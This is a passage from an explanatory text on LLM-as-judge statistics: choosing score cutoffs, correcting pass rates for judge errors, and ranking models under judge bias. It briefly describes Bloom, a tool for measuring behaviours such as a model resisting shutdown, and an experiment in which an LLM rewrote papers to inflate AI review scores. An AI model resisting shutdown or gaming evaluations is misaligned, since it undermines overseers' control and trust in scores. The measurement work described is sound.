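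In the running example, the share of acceptable answers is 94% at a score of 9 or 10, 83% at 8, 67% at 7 and 38% at 6. If a false accept is as bad as a false reject, the company should therefore accept answers that score 7 or more. If a false accept is three times as bad, the cutoff should be 8, and if it is ten times as bad, 9. These cutoffs give the lowest totals in the table, which adds up all errors, counting each false reject as 1 and each false accept as 1, 3 or 10.

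| Cutoff | False accepts | False rejects | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, false accept costs 3 | Total cost, false accept costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept all) | 300 | 0 | 300 | 900 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 200 | 30 | 230 | 630 | 2,030 |
| 7 | 120 | 80 | **200** | 440 | 1,280 |
| 8 | 60 | 200 | 260 | **380** | 800 |
| 9 | 20 | 400 | 420 | 460 | **600** |
| Reject all | 0 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |

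People rarely know the exact ratio. They may be sure that a false accept is worse without knowing whether it is twice or three times as bad. Shepard therefore suggests trying several plausible ratios and seeing how each one affects the pass rate. In the example, cutoffs of 7 and 8 are equally good at two to one, each with a weighted error total of 320, and 8 is better at three to one. The company has to choose between passing 74% and 56% of answers, and thinking more about how bad each kind of error is could settle the choice.

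The rule compares a probability with a threshold, so it works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the company treated a score of 6 as a 60% chance that an answer was acceptable, and both kinds of error cost the same, it would accept every answer that scored 6. This would avoid 50 false rejects but add 80 false accepts, raising the total cost from 200 to 230.

A small labelled sample may not be enough either. If the company labelled only 100 answers, about 18 would have a score of 7. If 67% of all answers with that score are acceptable, the experts would find 12 of the 18 acceptable on average, but could easily find 9 or 15. Finding 15 would justify a cutoff of 7 even if accepting a bad answer were three times as bad as rejecting a good one, while finding 9 would leave that cutoff in doubt even if the two errors were equally bad. Extra labels are more useful for answers with scores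 near the likely cutoff, since labels for very high or very low scores are unlikely to change the decision.

The best cutoff also depends on what share of the answers are acceptable. Suppose the chatbot gets worse, so that only 500 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, while the judge scores good and bad answers as before. Because there are now more bad answers for the judge to overrate, the share of acceptable answers falls from 94% to 87% at a score of 9 or 10, from 83% to 68% at 8, and from 67% to 46% at 7. If accepting a bad answer is as bad as rejecting a good one, the best cutoff moves from 7 to 8. If it is three times as bad, the best cutoff moves from 8 to 9, and if it is ten times as bad, the company should no longer accept any answer based on the judge's score alone. A company that uses the same cutoff for two chatbots of different quality is therefore probably using the wrong cutoff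 for at least one of them.

### In what sense cutoffs are arbitrary

Glass, an education researcher, doubted that any method could justify a pass mark. He examined six approaches, including expert panels and cost calculations, and concluded that each was either openly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. A 1978 journal version of his critique started a controversy among measurement specialists. Both versions describe the decision to pass a certain share of people as "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined".

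According to Shepard, the most widely adopted reply came from Popham, who conceded that setting standards requires judgement but denied that it has to be capricious. People who consider the evidence carefully can set reasonable, defensible standards. Hambleton, Popham and Scriven also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. If someone is going to pass or fail people anyway, a valid test with an imperfect cutoff should lead to better decisions than no test.

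Scriven had already made this point to Glass in conversation, and Glass disagreed. "Nothing may be safer and better than an arbitrary something", he wrote, citing a Florida school district. In 1975, the district replaced a single IQ cutoff for special-education classes with a definition that required pupils to fall below several cutoffs at once. Few pupils met all the conditions, so the new definition in effect changed hundreds of decisions at the same time, and regular classes filled with pupils whom their teachers had no training or materials to teach. The district restored the old rule after a month. Glass would have moved the old cutoff slightly and watched what happened. More generally, he wanted educators to ask whether results were getting better or worse instead of whether they were good enough. He admitted that this raises the same problem, since someone has to decide how large a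 decline calls for action.

Whether a flawed cutoff is better than none depends on whether anyone needs a yes-or-no decision. Shepard argues that certifying a doctor requires such a decision but evaluating a teaching programme does not. Similarly, a company using an LLM judge has to send or withhold each chatbot answer, but it can compare two chatbots by their average scores without a cutoff.

The dispute did not produce a shared theory. But according to *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, more specialists came to reject the idea that a panel estimates a correct cutoff that already exists.

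The word "arbitrary" covers several different complaints, and the cost rule deals with some of them better than others. It answers the complaint that the choice of cutoff is capricious and unexamined, but not the complaint that it rests on a value judgement. As Glass pointed out, someone still has to say how bad each error is, and people will disagree. The rule does make that judgement explicit, so that others can dispute it, and it shows how much the disagreement matters. In the running example, 7 is the best cutoff as long as a false accept is between about 0.6 and 2 times as bad as a false reject, so two managers who put the ratio at 0.8 and 1.5 would choose the same cutoff.

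The cost rule also depends on the value judgements behind the experts' labels. Of the 180 answers that scored 7, the experts found 120 acceptable. If a stricter panel had rejected 31 of those 120, fewer than half of the 180 would be acceptable, and the best cutoff at equal costs would be 8. Glass made the same objection to pass marks that testers derive from another exam, because they depend on how that exam's pass mark was justified. *Some thoughts on the use of decision theory to set cutoff scores*, a reply to a 1984 article by de Gruijter and Hambleton, argues that some of the problems they raised disappear with the right choices within decision theory, while others are inherent in testing for mastery.

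Critics also object that a cutoff puts nearly identical items on opposite sides of the line. Quality usually varies continuously, so no natural gap separates the good from the bad. Glass compared minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose", a concept the pharmacologist Trevan rejected in 1927 because no dose is just enough to kill all animals of a species while a slightly smaller one kills none. Shepard agreed that people just above and just below a pass mark are virtually indistinguishable, and thought better methods would never solve this problem.

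For the company, the cost rule largely answers this complaint. If a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection each cost 1, rejecting an answer that has a 51% chance of being acceptable has an expected cost of 0.51, and accepting it has an expected cost of 0.49. The choice therefore makes little difference to the company when an item is close to the threshold. But it matters a great deal to a student, who either gets the certificate or doesn't. A low expected cost to the examiner does not justify failing one student while passing an equally good one. Sending a middle band of cases to a human reviewer can reduce this unfairness, but the same problem arises at the edges of the band.

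The judge's random error can be larger than the distance between an item's score and the cutoff. In the German law benchmark, the judge's typical error is 10.8 points and the pass mark is 50, so a solution that scores 53 could easily deserve to fail.

Calibrated probabilities already take this error into account. The noisier a judge is, the less its scores separate good items from bad ones, and the closer the share at each score comes to the overall share of 70%. The rule makes the best use of these less informative scores, but it cannot make a single decision repeatable. If the same answer would score 6 on one run and 7 on the next, the decision still depends on chance. Only a more consistent judge or an average over several runs would make it more repeatable.

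### A proposed journal pre-screen

Boos (2026), in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, proposes that a journal use LLM judges to decide which submissions reach human reviewers. Three models would score each manuscript from 1 to 5 on methodological rigour, statistical coherence, clarity and citations. In the rubric, a 3 is "borderline" and a 5 is "strong". A manuscript passes if its overall mean is at least 3.5 and no criterion averages below 2 across the models. Otherwise it goes back to the author with the models' comments.

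Boos calls these numbers a "working value" that needs recalibration once pilot data exist. That is fair, because the journal has no labelled sample yet and nobody can say how likely a manuscript with a mean of 3.5 is to be sound. The cutoff is a round number based on the scale's labels, halfway between "borderline" and the next whole point.

The rule has some odd consequences. A manuscript with means of 2 for rigour, 2 for statistics, 5 for clarity and 5 for citations passes because its overall mean is exactly 3.5, while a manuscript with 3.4 on everything fails. A single score can also change the decision. If one model lowers one of the twelve scores by a point, the overall mean falls by 0.08, which is enough to send back a manuscript that was exactly at the cutoff.

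Authors may also consent in advance to rejection without any human review, which happens if at least two of the three models score the same criterion below 3.5. The system checks this condition before it considers the overall mean. If the models use whole numbers, two scores of 3 ("borderline") for clarity would be enough to reject a manuscript, even if the other ten scores were all 5 and the overall mean was 4.67. Boos acknowledges that a manuscript can pass the cutoff for the mean and still meet the condition for rejection. A cutoff of 3.5 is therefore much stricter for single scores than for the mean.

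The consequences of an error also differ between the two routes. A false accept takes up the time of three human reviewers, who can still reject the manuscript. By default, a false reject means an extra round of revision, and every manuscript that the author doesn't withdraw eventually reaches a person. If the author has opted in, a false reject can return a sound paper that no person has read. This does more harm than an extra revision, so under the cost rule, rejection would require stronger evidence that the manuscript is poor.

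The scores may not be accurate enough to support a precise cutoff. Boos cites a test by Shen and colleagues in which the best of five open models, under its best settings, assigned 35% of 200 transplantation manuscripts to the correct quarter of a journal-quality ranking. Guessing would get 25% right if the four quarters were equally common. Boos takes this as support for leaving the final decision to people.

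### AI scores on a conference's scale

A cutoff that suits human reviewers' scores may not suit those of AI reviewers, even on the same scale. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and those based on Anthropic's Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. If a conference treated a 6 as the mark of a good paper, the average score from either model would be above the cutoff, while the average human score would be well below it.

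Subtracting the difference between the average AI and human scores would make the averages match but would not fix the order of the papers. The AI scores correlated only weakly with the human ones (0.15) and more strongly with each other (0.49). Agreement between two AI reviewers is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with them.

Baumann and colleagues also examined reviews that people had submitted to the conference. A detection tool had labelled 21% of its 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. For the 8,015 papers with at least one review labelled this way and at least one other, the researchers tested how well the average score from each kind of review predicted acceptance. They used the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5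 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every accepted paper scored higher than every rejected one.

The AUC was 0.822 for the human scores and 0.710 for the AI scores, which means the human scores put about 82% of such pairs in the right order and the AI scores about 71%. The judge in the running example also has an AUC of 0.82 if each row of its table counts as one score, since it orders 172,700 of the 210,000 pairs correctly.

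The comparison probably overstates the advantage of human judgement. Papers at the conference averaged about four reviews, and most reviews were not AI-generated, so the human average will often have combined more reviews and been less noisy. The people who made the decisions also saw the scores and may have given more weight to reviews that seemed thoughtful. A reviewer who had an LLM write the text may still have chosen the score. Acceptance also doesn't prove quality, because it depends partly on which reviewers a paper happens to get.

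A high AUC doesn't help in choosing a cutoff because, like a correlation, it would stay the same if every AI score rose by three points. To choose one, the conference would need to know, for each AI score, what share of papers people consider acceptable.

That share can also change once authors know about the cutoff. Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM each paper's source text and AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewrites had no human supervision and did not improve the science, but AI scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Such a rewrite could lift a paper from just below a fixed cutoff to above it. The pre-screen that Boos proposes would send the models' comments to authors, who could use them for the same kind of rewrite. A cutoff the journal had calibrated on manuscripts from before the pre-screen would then be too lenient.

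### Bloom's 7 out of 10

Bloom is a tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a given behaviour, such as resisting being shut down. It generates test conversations, and an LLM judge scores each one from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) counts the behaviour as present at a score of 7 or more and reports the share of conversations that reach that score as the elicitation rate. The published results cover four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model.

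Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations covering 12 behaviours and compared judges' scores with these labels. Claude Opus 4.1, the judge in the published results, had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, at 0.86. When they grouped the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), the judge and the human labels agreed most often in the low and high groups.

This is good evidence that the judge recognises clear cases. However, the elicitation rate depends on the line between 6 and 7, which separates the medium and high groups. With 40 conversations spread over 12 behaviours, too few fall near that line to show how often the judge puts a conversation on the wrong side of it for any one behaviour. Scores also varied most between repeats of a scenario when its average score was in the middle of the scale. Part of this variation can come from the judge. When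 Gupta and colleagues had the same conversations scored five times, the scores from Claude models hardly ever changed, but those from GPT-5 varied considerably.

Whether 7 is a sensible cutoff depends on how people use the result. A safety team looking for conversations to investigate would probably prefer a lower one, because missing a serious case is worse than reading a harmless conversation. For comparing models, the exact cutoff matters less than applying the same one to all of them and checking that the result holds at other cutoffs.

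### Reporting results at several cutoffs

Such a check is easy because it uses scores the judge has already produced. One of Bloom's automated summaries describes a model that the researchers had instructed to be excessively optimistic in certain contexts. In that summary, 60% of the conversations scored 1 to 3 and 24% scored 7 to 9. A cutoff of 7 counts about a quarter of the conversations as showing the behaviour, while a cutoff of 4 counts 40%. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only one may get the wrong impression.

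Changing the cutoff can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A scores 8 in 20 of 100 conversations and 2 in the rest, while model B scores 6 in 60 of 100 and 2 in the rest. If scores of 7 or more count as showing the behaviour, the rate is 20% for A and 0% for B. If scores of 6 or more count, the rate is 20% for A and 60% for B. A has more severe cases and B has more moderate ones, and no single rate shows both differences. A looks better on average score, with 3.2 against B's 4.4, but the averages don't show that only A had severe cases.

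Pass rates also change a lot with score differences near the cutoff and not at all with differences elsewhere. On the published law exams, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 51.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 44.6. These averages are only about 7 points apart, but they fall on either side of the pass mark of 50, and the pass rates were 50% and 26%. But if an update to the customer-service chatbot raised all 130 answers in the lowest row to a score of 6, the pass rate at a cutoff of 7 would not change. For evaluating a programme, Shepard recommends reporting the mean and the quartiles (the scores below which a quarter, half and three-quarters of the results fall).

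For decisions on individual items, the report should show the errors at each cutoff and the cost ratios for which that cutoff is best. In the running example, it would look like this:

| Cutoff | Pass rate | Share of accepted answers that are acceptable | False accepts | False rejects | Best if a false accept costs this many times a false reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87% | 77% | 200 | 30 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
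| 7 | 74% | 84% | 120 | 80 | 0.6 to 2 |
| 8 | 56% | 89% | 60 | 200 | 2 to 5 |
| 9 | 32% | 94% | 20 | 400 | 5 to 15 |

Readers who weigh the two errors differently from the company can find their own cutoff in the table. If a false accept is more than 15 times as bad as a false reject, the company would do better to reject every answer than to use this judge at any of these cutoffs.

The company should still choose its main cutoff before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick the one that makes its chatbot look best. Nedelsky gave similar advice for exams in 1954. His method includes a constant that sets how strict the pass mark is, and he wanted instructors to agree on its value before they knew their students' scores.

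## Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A company deciding whether to release a chatbot often looks only at its pass rate. Suppose the rule is to release a chatbot if at least 75% of its answers are acceptable. The chatbot in the running example just misses, with an observed pass rate of 74% at a cutoff of 7. A second chatbot, tested on 1,000 answers with the same judge and cutoff, has 78%. The company would release the second, but the judge's errors affect both percentages.

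### Deriving the corrected rate

The answers that a judge passes are of two kinds, acceptable answers that it rightly passes and unacceptable ones that it wrongly passes. The observed pass rate is therefore:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For the first chatbot, this is 0.70 × 0.886 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.74. Normally the company doesn't know the true rate, but it can estimate sensitivity and specificity from a labelled sample. Solving for the true rate gives:

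corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The result is 0.34 / 0.486, or 70%, the same rate the experts found. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the gap between how often the judge passes acceptable answers (89%) and how often it passes unacceptable ones (40%). The observed difference between two systems is the true difference multiplied by J. With the same error rates, the second chatbot's 78% is corrected to 78.2%, so an observed gap of 4 points corresponds to a true gap of about 8. The judge's errors inflate the pass rates of weak systems most. A chatbot with only 40% acceptable answers would have an observed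 pass rate of 59%.

The corrected rate is the same at any cutoff, as long as the error rates and the pass rate are measured at that cutoff. At a cutoff of 8, the observed rate is 56%, sensitivity is 0.714 and specificity is 0.80, and the formula again gives 70%. The error rates must also come from the same version of the judge as the pass rate. If an update lowered every score by one point and the company kept using the old error rates, the formula would correct the new pass rate of 56% to 33%. To avoid this, the company can have the new judge rescore the labelled sample, as it would with an anchor set.

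### Two sources of uncertainty

The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The answers that the judge scores, called the test set, are a sample of what the chatbot might write, and the labelled sample gives only estimates of the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues combine both in a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges contain the true value. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance:

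variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *spec*(1 − *spec*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *sens*(1 − *sens*)/*m*₁] / J²

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the size of the test set and *t* is the corrected rate. The labelled sample contains *m*₀ unacceptable and *m*₁ acceptable answers. The first term comes from the test set and the other two from the labelled sample. Dividing by J² makes the interval much wider when the judge is weak.

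Suppose the company has a test set of 1,000 answers and a separate labelled sample of 140 acceptable and 60 unacceptable answers, on which the judge has the error rates above. The corrected pass rate is 70%, plus or minus 12.2 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the labelled sample, so scoring millions more answers would reduce the margin only to 10.8 points. Without the correction, the company would report 74%, plus or minus 2.7 points, a range that excludes the true rate.

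Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The researchers also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better, and estimated how often each of six models wins. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

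A pass rate still needs correcting when the judge agrees closely with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems. In one setting, a pass-or-fail judge had a kappa of 0.81, but a test on its raw verdicts found a difference in about 37% of comparisons, when it should have found one in 5%.

### When the human labels alone are more precise

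The company could also ignore the judge and report the experts' pass rate on the 200 labelled answers. That gives 70% plus or minus 6.4 points, about half the margin of the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction does better than human labels alone, assuming an unlimited test set. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and even then whether the correction does better depends on the true pass rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences.

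Prediction-powered inference uses the same data differently. It starts from the experts' pass rate on the labelled sample and adjusts it if the judge passes a different share of the test set:

estimate = experts' rate on labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on test set − judge's rate on labelled sample)

Suppose the experts pass 70% of the labelled sample, while the judge passes 74% of that sample and 77% of the test set. The labelled answers are probably slightly worse than those in the test set overall. With λ at its best value for this judge, about 0.44, the estimate rises from 70% to 71.3%. The worse the judge, the closer the best λ is to zero, so a useless judge leaves the experts' rate almost unchanged.

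| Method | Data | Margin of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 1,000 judged answers | ±2.7 points, around the wrong value |
| Corrected rate | 1,000 judged and 200 labelled | ±12.2 points |
| Experts' labels alone | 200 labelled | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,000 judged and 200 labelled | ±5.6 points |

For a single chatbot with its own random labelled sample, prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice. The Rogan–Gladen formula has the advantage that the labelled sample can contain a different share of acceptable answers than the test set. Lee and colleagues simulated a system with a true rate of 50% and varied the share in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. Their Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, while the prediction-powered estimate did not. This suggests that evaluators could save work by labelling one chatbot's answers and reusing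 the judge's error rates for the next.

### Sharing a labelled sample between systems

Reusing the error rates is safe only if the judge makes errors equally often on both systems' answers. Suppose the second chatbot writes bad answers so fluently that the judge catches only 45% of them instead of 60%. Its corrected pass rate is then 0.23 / 0.336, or 68.5%, rather than 78.2%, which is slightly below the first chatbot's rate and well below the required 75%. A confidence interval calculated with the judge's error rates on the first chatbot would not account for this difference, since it covers only chance variation in the samples.

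Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the mistake. If the labels come from system A and the company applies them to system B, then with very large samples:

error in B's corrected rate = [*t* × (sensitivity on B − sensitivity on A) − (1 − *t*) × (specificity on B − specificity on A)] / J for A

where *t* is B's true rate. In the example this is 0.315 × 0.15 / 0.486, or 9.7 points. A weak judge again makes matters worse, because J is in the denominator.

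Fiedler studied the problem on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with two small models of similar accuracy, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key, and a third of the questions were used as the labelled sample. The shared version used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the current system and Gemma a possible replacement. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

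| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw | Corrected, shared labels | Corrected, own labels | Prediction-powered, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.3 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Gemma was better in biology, but the raw pass rates put Qwen ahead, and the shared correction widened Qwen's lead. The judge, Mistral Large, had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Even with separate labels for each model, the Rogan–Gladen formula gave an interval for the gap of −64 to +53 points, which was too wide to show which model was better. Prediction-powered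 inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap, and its intervals excluded the true value. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for a better estimator.

The maths results are more worrying because there was little warning of the error. The two models were practically tied, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. A company could have thought it safe to share the labels, because for both judges the confidence interval for the difference in J between the models included zero. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.12 lower for Gemma than for Qwen. That difference was too small to be statistically clear, but by Fiedler's formula it accounts for most of the error. Prediction-powered inference, with labels for both models, put the gap between them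 within a point of zero.

Sharing a labelled sample is therefore hard to justify when two systems are close, which is when the company most needs a precise comparison. Checking whether it is justified also requires labelled answers from both systems, which uses up part of the saving. A separate labelled sample for each system is the safer default.

### How many labels a pass rate needs

The number of labels depends on how precise the answer has to be. Without a judge, a margin of 5 points around a pass rate of 70% takes 0.70 × 0.30 × (1.96 / 0.05)², or 323 human labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many a judge can save when people label a random part of the judged answers and the estimate combines both sources, much as prediction-powered inference does. Rearranged, Kim's formula is:

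labels needed = *n*\* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × *n*\*/*N*)

Here *n*\* is the number of human labels needed without a judge, *N* is the number of judged answers and R² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In Kim's example, *n*\* is 200 and R² is 0.70, so 65 human labels are enough with 2,000 judged answers. Judging more answers can't reduce the number of human labels needed below *n*\* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in this example.

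The judge in the running example is much weaker, with an R² of 0.26. With 2,000 judged answers, the company would need 250 labels instead of 323, and it would need at least 240 however many answers the judge scored. Arawjo recommends an R² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below about 0.2 not worth using. He also recommends at least 30 labels per system, but that is only the minimum for the statistics to work properly. With 30 labels, 1,000 judged answers and an R² of 0.4, a pass rate of 70% would still have a margin of error of about 13 points.

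Lee and colleagues mention that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide, but in their example the observed rate is 30% and the judge's specificity is 0.7. This makes the corrected rate zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because a rate can't be negative. By their formula, the same judge and 200 labels, split equally between acceptable and unacceptable answers, would give an interval about 16 points wide at an observed rate of 70%.

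A company will need somewhat fewer labels if it concentrates them where the judge predicts people's judgments poorly. Kim considers two groups of 500 answers, one with an R² of 0.8 and the other with an R² of 0.3. Labelling 33 answers from the first group and 61 from the second gives an estimate as precise as 200 labels would without a judge. Labelling the same share of both groups would take about 101 labels instead of 94, so the gain is small unless the groups differ a lot. These plans depend on a guess at R², usually from a pilot study, and if the guess is too high, the company will label too few answers.

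A labelled sample can look large enough but contain almost none of one kind of answer. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used an LLM judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. People had labelled 201 titles from three catalogues, but only three of the labelled film titles were missing from the film catalogue, far too few to estimate specificity. For three of the four models tested, the corrected share of nonexistent films was below zero. A chatbot that rarely gives bad answers poses the same problem, so the company may have to search for bad answers to label. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows this if the bad answers found are typical of the rest, but prediction-powered inference needs a random sample or known selection probabilities.

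Arawjo also advises against using the labelled sample to improve the judge. If someone adjusts the prompt until the judge agrees with those labels, the judge will look more accurate on them than on new answers, and the correction will be too small.

### The verdicts on single answers stay the same

Correcting the first chatbot's pass rate from 74% to 70% doesn't change which answers the judge accepts, so customers still receive the 120 unacceptable answers it accepted. The correction shows that false accepts outnumber false rejects by 40, but not which answers the judge got wrong.

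In a real example from Ravikumar, the judge's overall pass rate was only 4 points below the human one, even though 24 of its 201 verdicts were wrong. It accepted 8 titles that the human annotator rejected and rejected 16 that the annotator accepted, so most of the errors cancelled out. That judge may be good enough for estimating how often a model invents titles, but all 24 errors would affect a shop that used it to filter recommendations. To reduce them, the shop would need a better judge or a person to check the doubtful cases.

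## Ranking systems and answers by judge scores

A company that wants to pick the best of several chatbots only needs to rank them correctly, not measure each one's pass rate accurately. Ranking is often easier because an error that affects all the chatbots equally cancels out. But a judge can favour one chatbot, and chance can decide the order of two that are close.

### Averages and pairwise verdicts

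One common way to rank systems with an LLM judge is to have it score every system's answers to the same questions, then order the systems by average score. MT-Bench does this with 80 two-part questions and scores from 1 to 10. If the score combines several dimensions, their weights also affect the ranking.

The other way is to have the judge compare two systems' answers at a time. The Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a ranking by giving each system a positive number, its strength, so that:

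probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose a judge compares three chatbots on 60 questions per pair. A beats B 40 times, B beats C 40 times and A beats C 48 times. Fitting the model means finding strengths at which each chatbot's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C achieve this.

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first wins | Expected wins | Actual wins |
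|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4/6 = 67% | 40 | 40 |
| B against C | 2/3 = 67% | 40 | 40 |
| A against C | 4/5 = 80% | 48 | 48 |

Real verdicts rarely fit this neatly. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would predict the same results. Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, which come from chess. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)). This is the same model on a different scale, where being twice as strong means a lead of about 120 points.

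In the example, counting wins would give the same order as the model, because every pair met equally often. The model is useful when systems face different opponents. Suppose chatbot D has met only C and won 40 of 60 comparisons, while E has met only A and won 20 of 60. D won twice as often, but both have a strength of 2, because E's opponent was four times as strong as D's.

Some benchmarks avoid this problem by comparing every system with the same baseline and ranking the systems by their win rates against it. Arena-Hard does this with 500 difficult prompts, and AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 prompts.

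### A harsh judge and a partial one

A judge that is equally harsh on every system doesn't change their ranking, unless some scores reach the bottom of the scale. But a judge that adds a point only to one chatbot's answers may rank that chatbot above a better one.

Both patterns appear in a test in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026). Five models answered the MT-Bench questions, and each then scored all the answers. The table gives the average scores, with each judge's highest in bold.

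| System | Judge: Qwen 2.5 7B | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | **8.02** | 8.98 | 8.20 | **9.88** | **8.68** |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | **8.67** | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | **9.06** | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | **8.02** | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

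As a judge, Claude scored every system 1.1 to 1.3 points lower than Gemini did. Because this difference was nearly uniform, the two judges' rankings were almost the same, and only GPT-5.2 and Claude, which were less than 0.1 points apart, swapped places. GPT-5.2 scored Gemini's answers 0.48 points lower than Claude did and its own 0.18 points higher, which was enough to put itself first. Llama put Claude first, so the five judges produced three different leaders. Qwen's averages for the systems were all within 0.15 points of one another, so it barely ranked them. It tied itself for first place, although it came last on the average of all five judges.

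GPT-5.2 may have favoured its own answers, or those answers may have had merits that the other judges missed. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because Zhu and colleagues compared each judge with the average of the five judges, not with human labels.

Scoring more answers doesn't correct a judge's bias. When the researchers repeatedly picked one of the five judges at random and had it score everything, its top-ranked system differed from the panel's about half the time, whether it scored 5 or 50 sampled answers per question. They propose rotating the judges instead, so that each scores an equal share of every system's answers. This needs no more judge calls, and it reduced the rate of disagreement with the panel over the top system from 51% to 20% with five answers per question, and to 0.2% with 50. But rotation only recovers the panel's ranking, including any bias that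 all five judges share.

The choice of judge doesn't always matter this much. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental health support conversations, four of the five judges ranked the systems identically. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MindEval's more specific rubric may leave judges less room to favour their own style.

### Order swapping and ties

A judge that compares two answers may favour the one in a particular position, as Norman and colleagues found for Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The usual remedy is to have the judge compare each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and to count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This stops a system from gaining an advantage from its position, but it doesn't show which answer is better when the judge chose by position. For example, if a judge always picked the first answer, every pair would count as a tie.

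The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so people often count each tie as half a win for each side. Dropping ties instead can change the ranking. Suppose system A wins 58 comparisons against a baseline and loses 42, while system B wins 30, ties 50 and loses 20. Counting ties as half a win puts A ahead, 58% to 55%, but dropping them puts B ahead, 60% to 58%.

### Circular preferences

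A judge may decide that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking is consistent with all three verdicts. If each winner took 40 of 60 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model would give all three systems the same strength and predict an even split for each pair, although the actual splits were two to one. A reader could not detect the cycle from the fitted strengths alone.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often judges contradict themselves. They used 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and were much closer in quality.

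The study uses two measures. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the two orders lead to conflicting verdicts. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

| Judge | Conflicting pairs, easy set | Conflicting pairs, hard set | Changes needed, easy set | Changes needed, hard set |
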